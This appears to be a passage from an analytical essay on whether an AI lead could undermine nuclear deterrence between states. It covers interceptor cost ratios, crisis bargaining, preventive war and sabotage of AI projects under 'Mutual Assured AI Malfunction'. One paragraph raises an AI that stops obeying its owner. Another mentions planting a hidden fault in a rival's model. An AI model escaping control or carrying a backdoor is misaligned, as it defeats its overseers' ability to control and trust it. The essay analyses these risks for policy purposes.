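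AI would be well suited to recognising decoys, but it would need good examples to learn from. B could hide its best decoys, or change how they behave in tests so that A's system learned the wrong patterns. B could also use hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre in flight, though each missile would then carry fewer warheads. Russia's Sarmat missile can carry 16 ordinary warheads or three gliders.

B could also attack without missiles. Fearon suggests that it could smuggle small nuclear weapons into A's territory or hide them near its ports, much as Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in 2025 to attack airfields. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to strike coastal cities, partly in response to American missile defences. Pimpale doubts that Poseidon works and thinks smuggling many bombs would be too likely to fail, but B might need only a few. Goldstein and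 Salib point out that a weaker state could also threaten to set off a large hidden stockpile on its own territory, which interceptors could not prevent and which might disrupt the global climate.

### Would AI make interceptors cheaper than missiles?

Pimpale's case depends on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends:

cost-exchange ratio = interceptors needed per missile × price of an interceptor ÷ price of a missile

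In Pimpale's example, B can build a missile for $1 million, and A needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. The ratio of A's cost to B's is 10, so B can make A's defence unaffordable by building more missiles. If AI reduces the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the ratio falls to 0.1, and B can no longer do this.

The example assumes a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale predicts elsewhere in the article that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor to $1 million and the ratio to 1. B could then keep its deterrent by matching A's spending, which might be difficult for a poorer state but not for China.

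Even a tenfold fall in costs would require big savings in production. Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28% to 48% of their spending, administration and sales 21% to 22%, and production and launch 31% to 51%. If AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall by a factor of between two and three. To reach a factor of ten, production costs would also have to fall by about 70% to 80%.

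Pimpale gives some evidence that AI could make military hardware cheaper. Star trackers, which tell a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although their parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the price covers design and testing, because these costs are spread over few sales. Defence companies also pay extra for paperwork and for staff with security clearances. But much factory knowledge is unwritten, and Pimpale accepts that AI may help less with mass production than with design.

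A more realistic test uses the price of existing American interceptors, which cost about $70 million each in 2011. Pimpale expects AI to bring that down to about $3 million. To have better than a 90% chance of stopping all of 100 warheads, A would need nine interceptors per warhead at the current success rate, or 900 in total. They would cost $63 billion at the old price and $2.7 billion at the new one. But each interceptor now sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, mostly for construction work that AI would do little to make cheaper. Nine hundred silos would cost $19 billion, seven times as much as the interceptors at the new price. Pimpale suggests sharing silos and putting many small interceptors on each rocket.

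Decoys could undo much of the saving. If each warhead travelled with 10 decoys that A could not distinguish from it, A would need 9,900 interceptors instead of 900. AI would have to make A better at recognising warheads as well as make its interceptors cheaper.

Interceptors in orbit have a different weakness. They circle the Earth, so only a few are within reach of any launch site at a given moment. Pimpale assumes that A needs 10,000 of them to stop one missile and 100,000 to stop ten fired together from the same place. Building and launching 100,000 would cost about $20 billion, if each interceptor costs $100,000 to build and the same to launch. That launch cost requires prices to fall from about $1,600 a kilogram to $100. At the current price, launching them would cost $160 billion.

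The United States could afford $20 billion, which is less than 3% of its yearly defence spending. But each additional missile in the same salvo would require another 10,000 interceptors, costing $2 billion. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum GreaterWrong, estimates that stopping one North Korean missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors, which would cost over $300 million at Pimpale's prices. On either estimate, B could add a missile for a tiny fraction of what A would spend to stop it. The orbital layer could therefore defend against a few surviving missiles, but not against a state that still has many and can fire them together.

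The cost advantage would also shrink if B obtained similar AI. If AI made both sides' hardware ten times cheaper, the interceptor would cost $1 million and the missile $100,000, and the ratio would return to 10.

### Which state adapts faster?

According to Winter-Levy, the outcome depends on how fast A turns AI progress into a usable advantage compared with how fast B adapts. The table gives Pimpale's estimates of how long some of the main steps would take, except for the last entry, which compares the Pentagon's figures for 2020 and 2025.

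| What A builds | Time needed | B's response | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites that follow launchers | At least one to two years | Mesh, cloth and decoys | Weeks to months |
| A network that finds submarines | Two to four years | New submarines | Five to seven years, even with AI |
| Defence against a weakened retaliation | Three to five years | More warheads | China added nearly 400 in five years |

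B's launchers look fairly safe on this timetable, provided B reacts when A starts launching satellites. Its submarines are in more danger, because B cannot redesign them as quickly as A might learn to find them. B could still change their patrol routes, protect them with ships and use decoys while it built new submarines.

To keep its advantage, A would also need an AI lead of several years, or one that grew while it was building its forces. Chinese models were probably three to nine months behind American ones in late 2026. If A needs three years to build its forces and B is nine months behind in AI, B will have AI as good as A's original system for more than two of those years.

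A very fast advance could change that. Suppose AI lets A field its new forces in six months, B gets comparable AI nine months after A, and B then needs a year to adapt. B would be vulnerable for 15 months:

period of vulnerability = B's AI lag + B's time to adapt − A's time to build

Generous and colleagues, who work at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, worry about how slowly nuclear forces change. Construction of the first of the new American Columbia-class submarines will run from 2020 to 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead usually take a decade. They suggest preparing many ways to retaliate, including weapons the United States developed but never deployed, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They warn that this could invite an arms race.

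The sceptics' arguments are weakest if A advances quickly. Fearon says the case for deterrence does not depend critically on when advanced AI arrives. But smuggling weapons, building decoys and isolating computers all take time, and B has to know that it needs these measures. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a very fast advance could change their conclusion. They are especially concerned about AI that extracts more information from data A already collects, because B might not notice the improvement. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines superintelligent AI finding a rival's weapons with new sensors and disabling them with billions of tiny drones.

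A would face delays too. Winter-Levy expects testing, military planning and political approval to take much longer than a laboratory breakthrough, especially for an attack with thousands of steps and no room for error. Pimpale assumed that AI would manage software tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 models could often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI might therefore be ready to design the new forces earlier than Pimpale expects, while the factories and launch sites they require might not speed up to match.

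B's own resources also matter. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time to develop AI and strengthen its deterrent. It concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI industry and could use that time well. Russia has far more warheads but almost no AI industry, so it could struggle to keep its forces up to date unless China helped. According to the essay, smaller nuclear powers are the most vulnerable because they have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them.

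## What could a lead achieve if nuclear retaliation stays possible?

If state A has a large AI lead but cannot stop state B from retaliating with nuclear weapons, the most A could achieve is what *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls "subnuclear dominance". A would be able to project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held. The paper distinguishes this from a "strategic monopoly", which would let A escape deterrence altogether and leave its rivals at its mercy.

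Hendrycks and colleagues give examples of weapons that might provide it: a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics, and advanced drones. None of these would remove B's nuclear weapons, so B might still answer an attack with a nuclear strike. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, the United States warned that it might use nuclear weapons after a major non-nuclear attack on its people or infrastructure. A therefore cannot decide alone which of its actions stay below the threshold for nuclear retaliation.

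### What dominance would consist of

AI could strengthen A's conventional forces with better drones, more accurate targeting and faster planning. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and expects that the first states to exploit AI in battle may make similar gains. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns that Chinese projects with an AI lead could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that producing drones takes minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines as well as a model with high benchmark scores, and that the country with the best model may not have the best factories.

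A could use cyber operations to disable the networks B's forces use to find targets and pass on orders. Fearon thinks this could greatly help A's conventional forces, at least for a while, if A could also find and remove every intruder from its own systems. If both states can break into each other's networks, neither can be sure that its weapons will work, which might make both more reluctant to attack.

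A would also gain economic power. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI chips to become a basis of national power because AI agents running on them can do the work of skilled employees. A could then enlarge its workforce by building data centres, and a rival's larger population would be less of an advantage.

Finally, A could control other states' access to AI. Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026), in *The AI Divide*, warn that competition between the United States and China, which hold most of the world's compute, could leave most other countries behind. Those countries will depend on one of the two for advanced AI, and the supplier can ask for favours in return. But they can switch suppliers. Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. According to CSIS's *Tokenpolitik*, these models match leading American ones on some important benchmarks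 and cost less to use. A government that Washington cut off could turn to them, although it would still need chips to run them.

### The Gulf War and the auction

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition's technology was roughly 20 to 30 years ahead, and included guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

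But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition had a limited aim. It drove Iraq out of Kuwait and stopped without marching on Baghdad, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. The war is good evidence that better technology can win a disputed territory quickly, but much weaker evidence about whether A could make a nuclear-armed government surrender. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would also defeat B's nuclear forces, but A would then have a strategic monopoly.

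Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. The stronger side can win even if it cares less about the prize. A serious conflict between two nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or by using a few nuclear weapons. B can keep bidding after its army has lost, so how much each side cares about the prize matters at least as much as conventional strength.

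A simple calculation shows how the auction works. Let V be what a state gains if the other side backs down, and C what it loses in a nuclear war. If backing down costs it nothing further, the state should stand firm as long as the risk of war is below

highest acceptable risk = V ÷ (V + C)

Suppose each state would lose 90 in a nuclear war, and B values the disputed territory at 10 while A values it at 2. B will accept up to a 10% risk of nuclear war, but A will accept only 2.2%, so A will back down first even if it has far better drones. If A's army marches on B's capital, B's stake might rise to 90, and B would then accept a risk of up to 50%.

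An AI lead changes the result if it makes nuclear war less damaging for A. Good enough missile defences might cut A's expected loss from 90 to 18, which would raise its limit to 10%. A would have to prevent four-fifths of the damage just to match B's limit. Real leaders don't know these numbers, and each has a reason to exaggerate how much they care about the outcome.

North Korea is Fearon's main example of a weak state that nuclear weapons protect. It has 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny, yet no great power can safely invade it, and the United States has not managed to make it give up its weapons. But North Korea also avoided invasion between the end of the Korean War in 1953 and its first nuclear test in 2006, when it had China as an ally and artillery that could hit Seoul, the South Korean capital. Nuclear weapons have probably made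 North Korea safer, but they cannot be the whole explanation for why it has not been invaded.

### What the American nuclear monopoly achieved

From 1945 to 1949 the United States had a greater advantage than A has here, because the Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. American leaders hoped this advantage would make Moscow more flexible. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes met the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in London to negotiate peace treaties. Molotov joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the conference ended without agreement.

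During the American nuclear monopoly, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Czech communists took power in February 1948, and in June Soviet forces blocked the roads and railways into West Berlin. President Truman sent Britain about 60 B-29s, the type of bomber that had bombed Hiroshima, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The Americans and British supplied the city by air for almost 11 months until Stalin lifted the blockade. The monopoly may have discouraged Soviet forces from shooting down the transport planes, but it did not prevent the blockade.

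Soviet troops left northern Iran in May 1946, after American pressure. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. The clearest gain was probably in Western Europe, where the bomb made it easier for the United States, with its small army, to promise to defend its allies. It made that promise in the NATO treaty of April 1949, four months before the first Soviet nuclear test.

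The US nuclear monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, and only about 30 aircraft could carry them. The country had also cut its armed forces from 12 million people to about 1.5 million, while the Soviet army was close enough to overrun Western Europe. A state with the first superintelligent AI could be in a similar position if it had too few chips to run many copies. But copying AI software is much easier than building another bomb was in 1946, so that state might turn a breakthrough into usable power faster.

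### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

Political scientists can study crises since 1949 in which both sides had nuclear weapons but one had many more. If a larger arsenal helps a state win such crises, an AI lead that strengthens A's nuclear forces might help A even when B can retaliate.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, argues that nuclear superiority helps a state in a crisis. A state with more weapons expects to suffer less in a nuclear war (a lower C in the formula above), so it will run a greater risk. Kroenig tested this on 52 "crisis dyads", each pairing a nuclear-armed state with a nuclear-armed opponent in one crisis. In Kroenig's later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, the superior state was more than ten times as likely as the inferior one to achieve its basic goals.

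The sample is smaller than it looks because it comes from only about 20 crises and counts each pair of states twice, once from each side. The state with nuclear superiority often had other advantages too. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had over 25,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 3,300, but the United States also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba. Soviet concessions therefore don't show which advantage mattered. The United States also made a concession, secretly agreeing to remove its missiles from Turkey.

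Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) reached the opposite conclusion from a different dataset. It covers 210 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001, many of them by states without nuclear weapons. Compellent threats, unlike deterrent ones, demand that a state change what it is doing or give something up. A threat counted as successful if the target complied without the challenger having to use force. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, nuclear-armed states succeeded only 10 times and did worse than other states.

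Sechser and Fuhrmann think a compellent threat works best when the state making it could seize what it wants and would suffer little from carrying out the threat. Nuclear weapons meet neither condition well, because they can destroy territory but not occupy it, and using them would bring international condemnation or retaliation. AI-enabled conventional forces could meet both conditions, so the poor record of nuclear blackmail doesn't imply that A's threats would fail.

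Kroenig objected that Sechser and Fuhrmann's data must be flawed, because the same data suggest that conventional strength doesn't help a state get its way. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that bargaining theory predicts this result. A strong state asks for more, and weak opponents often give in before it makes a formal threat, so the formal threats it does make are in the harder cases. But this reply weakens their finding, since the same process could hide a real advantage from nuclear weapons.

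Downes and Glaser, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, think both sides of the debate neglect how states choose which crises to enter. When states can see a crisis coming, those that expect to lose stay out. The rest are closely matched in strength and commitment, so nobody can predict the winner. A surprise threat gives its target no chance to stay out. A sudden AI lead could produce more crises that begin with surprise threats, and the Cold War record would then be a poor guide to their outcomes.

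Later work has not settled the dispute. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, emphasises an arsenal's ability to survive an attack rather than its relative size. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* examines who starts crises, and its results cast doubt on the benefits of superiority. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, describes the statistical findings as conflicting. They may conflict because nuclear crises differ too much to follow a single rule, as *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests. On this evidence, A should not expect superiority alone to make B give way.

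### From AI capability to national power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks, might affect the balance between the United States and China. It identifies five mechanisms: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control, and political effects. None of these is automatic, because AGI has to do particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, which it won't always do.

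Faster growth could eventually give A an overwhelming advantage without a war. Aschenbrenner thinks growth of tens of percent a year is plausible. If A and B start with equal economies and A grows by 30% a year while B grows by 5%, A's economy will be more than eight times the size of B's after a decade. *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World* argues that the leading country might gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without breaking any international norms. In RAND's model of two competing economies, better AI leads to wider use, companies learn from that use, and the profits pay for more hardware.

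Work that AI cannot do may slow A's gains from AI. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest links. The work left to people limits output, just as waiting for experiments limits AI research. Output can rise at most twofold when AI does half of all work, and at most tenfold when it does nine-tenths. The largest gains therefore come late, after AI has taken over most of the difficult remaining tasks. B may catch up in the meantime, and even a much richer A could not safely invade B while B still had its nuclear weapons.

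A could influence what people in other countries believe, especially if they get their news and advice from A's models. The Chinese open-weight models that limit American control over access also limit this influence, since countries can choose between suppliers. Governments can also block foreign services, as China does. Fearon doubts that AI could persuade large majorities to adopt a single view, and expects propaganda from many sources to increase distrust and division instead. A might therefore find it easier to weaken B's society than to win its support.

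Military applications would probably arrive unevenly. In *Engines of Power*, Ding argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change military power broadly but after a delay, because much of their effect comes through a more productive economy. These technologies can also reinforce existing differences between states, so a delay doesn't guarantee that B will catch up. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* predicts that AGI will make better and faster decisions than people, but suggests that this may not transform warfare as much as one might think.

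Fearon adds that, besides the delays of production and testing, disagreements among people and organisations slow the thousands of decisions needed to put a new weapon into use. If both sides get AI, Fearon guesses it will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground where sensors can find them. But A can use missiles, blockades and cyberattacks without sending troops across that ground, so a good defence would protect B's territory better than its trade or power supply.

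A would lose power if it lost control of its AI. The argument for racing assumes an AI strong enough to overcome a superpower's armed forces, and an AI that strong would also threaten A if it stopped obeying instructions. A can reduce this danger by testing its systems for longer and limiting what they can access, but both precautions use up part of its lead.

The political effects could also hurt the leader. If AI puts many people out of work before the gains reach them, A may have to spend its attention and money at home. CNAS recommends programmes to cushion these effects and prevent a loss of social cohesion. A government that shares the gains well could instead become more stable and have more to offer its allies, so the outcome does not depend on AI capability alone.

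### Which threats and promises would others believe?

A's conventional threats would become more believable if AI let A carry them out without losing many soldiers. B might doubt that A would accept losing 50,000 soldiers over a disputed island, but not that A would send 50,000 drones. A's nuclear threats would gain much less credibility, because B could still destroy A's cities and A would have as much reason as before to avoid a nuclear war.

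Cyber threats are hard to make credible because B may think A is bluffing unless A describes the flaw it plans to exploit, and B can then fix that flaw. A can prove its ability by attacking something minor, but B may then find the same flaw elsewhere in its systems.

A's allies have to judge whether A would risk its own cities for theirs. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked President Kennedy whether the United States would trade New York for Paris, and France went on to build its own nuclear force. An AI lead could make A's promise to defend its allies more believable by letting A defend them with conventional weapons alone. A would then not have to start a nuclear war to save an ally, and B would have to decide whether to start one after its invasion failed.

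The same lead might make A's allies less important to it. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make advanced AI chips at home so that a conflict over Taiwan cannot cut off its supply. Domestic production would make the United States more secure but give it one less reason to defend Taiwan, with which it has no defence treaty. The governments in Beijing and Taipei might both notice this change. Allies that doubted A's promises could seek nuclear weapons of their own or make a separate deal with B.

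Any state's nuclear threats over lesser interests are hard to believe. In 1982, Argentina had no nuclear weapons but still invaded the Falkland Islands, a territory of nuclear-armed Britain, which retook them with conventional forces. If A's AI-enabled forces could always win a conventional fight like this, B would have to either accept the loss or make a nuclear threat that A might not believe.

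A could use this weakness to take what it wants in small pieces. Suppose even B's mildest nuclear warning carries a 2% risk of war. B will accept up to a 10% risk to keep a territory worth 10, so it will give the warning if A tries to take all of it. If A takes a tenth of the territory, worth 1, B will accept at most a 1.1% risk, so it gives no warning. After ten steps, A has the whole territory. B's best response is to treat the first step as the start of the series, but it then has to convince A that it would risk nuclear war over something small.

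NATO faced a version of this problem when it feared that Soviet conventional forces could overrun Western Europe. By the late 1960s the United States had about 7,000 nuclear weapons there, many of them short-range weapons that commanders might have had to use early or lose. These weapons made a nuclear response to an invasion more believable, but they also made an accidental or hasty one more likely. A weaker B could also accept a higher risk of accidental or hasty use to make its nuclear threats more believable.

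A also has to convince B that giving in will end A's demands. If B surrenders a territory or closes an AI project, it will be weaker the next time A demands something. The faster A's lead grows, the harder it is for A to make a believable promise to stop. B may therefore refuse even a modest demand from a much stronger rival, which would help explain why powerful states so often fail to get their way by threats alone.

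## Why might the state that is falling behind strike first?

State B has a reason to attack early if it expects state A to become dominant and can't trust A to be moderate afterwards. This would be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming too strong. In a preemptive attack, a state strikes because it thinks its enemy is about to. B might attack even if it doesn't expect A to. Fearon argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger.

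### Why A's promises would count for little

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some deal that both prefer to fighting. A could promise to leave B's territory and government alone, and B could promise not to attack. But no court or police force can enforce A's promise, and A may gain by breaking it once A is dominant. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It can cause a war even if each government knows exactly how strong the other is and what the other wants.

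Germany's leaders had this worry in 1914. They feared that a growing army would let Russia push harder in the Balkans and endanger Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have gained by promising restraint, but Fearon thinks nobody could have enforced such a promise, so it wasn't worth proposing. The fear made Germany's leaders much more willing to risk war, though it probably did not cause the First World War by itself.

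A simple example shows how the reasoning works. Let everything that A and B dispute be worth 1. B would win a war now with probability 0.5, but with a probability of only 0.1 once A's lead has matured. War costs B 0.15, so

value of fighting now = 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35

If B waits, A can demand almost everything, because B would do so badly in a later war. Waiting is therefore worth 0.1 or less to B, so B does better by fighting now, despite an even chance of losing. A would rather give B 0.4 than fight, but it would have no reason to keep giving B that much after its lead matured.

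In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and fast. While B is still strong, A can try to buy it off, and a slow shift gives A more time to do so. Suppose A lets B have everything in dispute until A's lead matures. If that period accounts for 10% of the total value, B gets 0.1 from it and 0.09 from the rest. That total of 0.19 is less than the 0.35 B would get by fighting, so B fights. If the period accounts for 40% of the value, B gets 0.46 and keeps the peace.

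B might also fight because keeping up is too expensive. Powell describes states that attack because deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. Suppose B had to spend 0.2 on weapons and data centres to keep its half of what is at stake. Peace would then be worth 0.3 to B, less than the 0.35 it expects from war. A long AI race could therefore end in an attack even if B never fell behind.

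According to Patell and Guest, an AI lead makes A's promises especially hard to believe. A penalty that would hurt A today might seem trivial once AI had made A far richer and stronger. The officials who made the promise might also leave office, or change their minds when dominance came within reach. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja write that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest consider that too pessimistic. If B doubts that A's lead will be decisive or permanent, a promise it only half believes may be enough to make it wait.

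### How sure B would have to be

A 2014 paper by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, summarised in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance), considers what happens when B is unsure whether power will shift. They point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's own military investments, such as a nuclear weapons programme. If a rival can see the investment, it can threaten to attack, which gives the state good reason not to begin. If the state can hide the investment, it may hope to finish before anyone notices. The rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone. Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear programme.

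The earlier numbers can include this doubt. If A's lead never becomes decisive, B keeps its half of what is at stake, and waiting is worth 0.5. If the lead does become decisive, waiting is worth 0.1. B then prefers to attack when

probability of the shift > cost of war ÷ fall in B's chance of winning

B's chance of winning falls by 0.4, from 0.5 to 0.1, which gives these results:

| Cost of war to B | Value of fighting now | How likely the shift must be for B to attack |
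|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | Over 12.5% |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | Over 37.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | Over 75% |
| 0.60 | −0.10 | B never attacks |

When B would lose little by going to war, it may attack on weak evidence that A is about to become dominant. In the first row, it would attack even if there were an 85% chance that A was not. Debs and Monteiro similarly conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against rivals that are not arming.

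The last row might represent a nuclear war. If fighting is worth −0.1 to B, B waits even if it is certain that A will become dominant, because the worst outcome of waiting is assumed to be worth 0. But B's government might value the loss of its independence at, say, −0.2, and would then prefer to fight. Patell and Guest warn that a state could accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to its sovereignty.

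B can also do something much smaller than start a war. Take an act of sabotage with a 60% chance of preserving the balance, a 30% chance of failing, and a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war. Its value to B is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−0.1) = 0.32

That is more than three times the value of waiting. B would prefer sabotage unless it valued a nuclear war at less than −2.3, a loss more than twice as large as everything in dispute. A nuclear war over a small territory would easily be that bad. But B might judge differently if it believed its survival as an independent state was at stake.

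### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a theory of deterrence based on sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutually assured destruction. If A made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project before it could succeed. A expects this, so it doesn't make the bid. The rivals would act because A might use a superintelligent AI against them, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. The risk of losing control could give B a reason to sabotage the project even if it trusted A's intentions.

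The three think MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage. B would start with espionage to find out what A was building. It could then use spies or hackers to secretly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply with cyberweapons, and finally bomb the buildings.

Both states have to understand this order of escalation for these threats to deter A without starting a larger war. Otherwise A might mistake a limited cyberattack for the opening of a general war. Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and to let rivals see enough of the work inside to tell a bid for dominance from ordinary AI work. They oppose a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, because rivals would notice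 its data centres and sabotage them.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, breaks the theory into three claims, with the United States as A and China as B. Delaney gives each claim a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70%).
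2. China will respond with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
3. The United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will work as described. The result would be 39% if each probability were ten percentage points higher, and 15% if each were ten points lower. The last two claims are linked, because China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

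The first claim depends on whether China's nuclear deterrent would survive an American AI lead. If Chinese leaders agree with Fearon that it would survive, they have much less to fear. They may also not expect superintelligence. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to it.

Much of the criticism concerns when China would act. A nuclear launch is a distinct event, but AI improves gradually, and the United States could expand its data centres so slowly that no single step seemed worth a war. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need clearer limits, which rivals could check in time to act. A state that can't tell how far its rival has got may also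 strike too early or too late.

Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before a member shoots it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no member would shoot. China could also reveal its limits by starting with small attacks. This reply is more convincing for cyber sabotage, which states already carry out against each other, than for missile strikes, where one misjudgement could start a war.

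Critics also doubt that sabotage would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr examined the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). One of them later summarized their objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that nuclear retaliation is certain to be devastating, but a sabotaged AI project might recover within months, so its owner may decide to take the risk.

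Delaney points out that most AI computing takes place in a small number of large data centres, which China could try to damage. It might be enough to plant a hidden fault in an American model, or convincingly claim to have done so, because the United States might then not trust that model with military work. At the extreme, China could explode nuclear weapons high above the United States. The electromagnetic pulse could wreck electronics and power grids over a wide area and set AI back by years, but this would be a nuclear attack and would risk retaliation. A conventional missile fired from China at a data centre would be risky too, because the United States could not tell from radar whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

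How much delay China needs depends on how far behind it is. If Chinese models trail by six months, sabotage that delays the leader by six months lets China catch up, as long as its own work continues. If they trail by three years, China would have to sabotage the leader repeatedly, even after the leader had learned to protect itself. MAIM is therefore most practical while the gap is small, which is also when China has the least reason to take the risk.

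The United States might back down. Delaney thinks its voters care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world. Both countries could also get most of what they want from a negotiated slowdown. But American leaders might think giving in would look weak, or assume China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. They would find it easier to agree if China offered to limit its own AI projects.

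MAIM works better if data centres are exposed and lack the strongest protection against hackers, because rivals can then monitor the work and don't have to resort to bombs. Weaker protection also makes it easier to steal a model, which could let a rival catch up without any sabotage. If the United States wanted to race ahead instead, it would do better to bury its data centres, spread its training over many sites and threaten severe retaliation.

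*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the case for racing, if true, also give the rival a strong reason to attack before it loses. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. A supporter of racing therefore has to explain why the rival would notice too late, be unable to stop the project or be too afraid to try.

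### Earlier attacks on weapons programmes

American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test. In July 1963 President Kennedy told the diplomat Averell Harriman to find out in Moscow whether Khrushchev would take action against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. Officials studied air strikes, sabotage by secret agents and commando raids from Taiwan. A State Department study in April 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an unprovoked attack. That September President Johnson's advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than strike first, and China tested one on 16 October. In terms of the formula, they expected too small a shift in power to justify even a moderately costly war.

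Israel has twice destroyed a rival's nuclear reactor. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back, but it expanded a secret uranium enrichment programme that inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein try harder to get one.

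In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building. Israel did not officially admit this until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to avoid retaliating. Syria never rebuilt the reactor. Hidden sabotage of an AI project could also make it easier for the project's owner not to retaliate, but it would deter the owners of other projects only if they heard about it.

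The strikes on Iran in 2025 were much larger. Israel began attacking nuclear sites, air defences, commanders and scientists on 13 June, and on 22 June the United States bombed three sites, including an enrichment plant under a mountain at Fordow. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. American estimates of the delay to Iran's programme ranged from a few months to two years. International inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

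The attackers in 2025 had excellent intelligence and controlled the skies, yet could not be sure how much time they had gained. An AI data centre is easier to find than a plant under a mountain, and advanced chips are hard to replace. But B could destroy every chip in a building and still leave A with its researchers, methods and copies of its models elsewhere.

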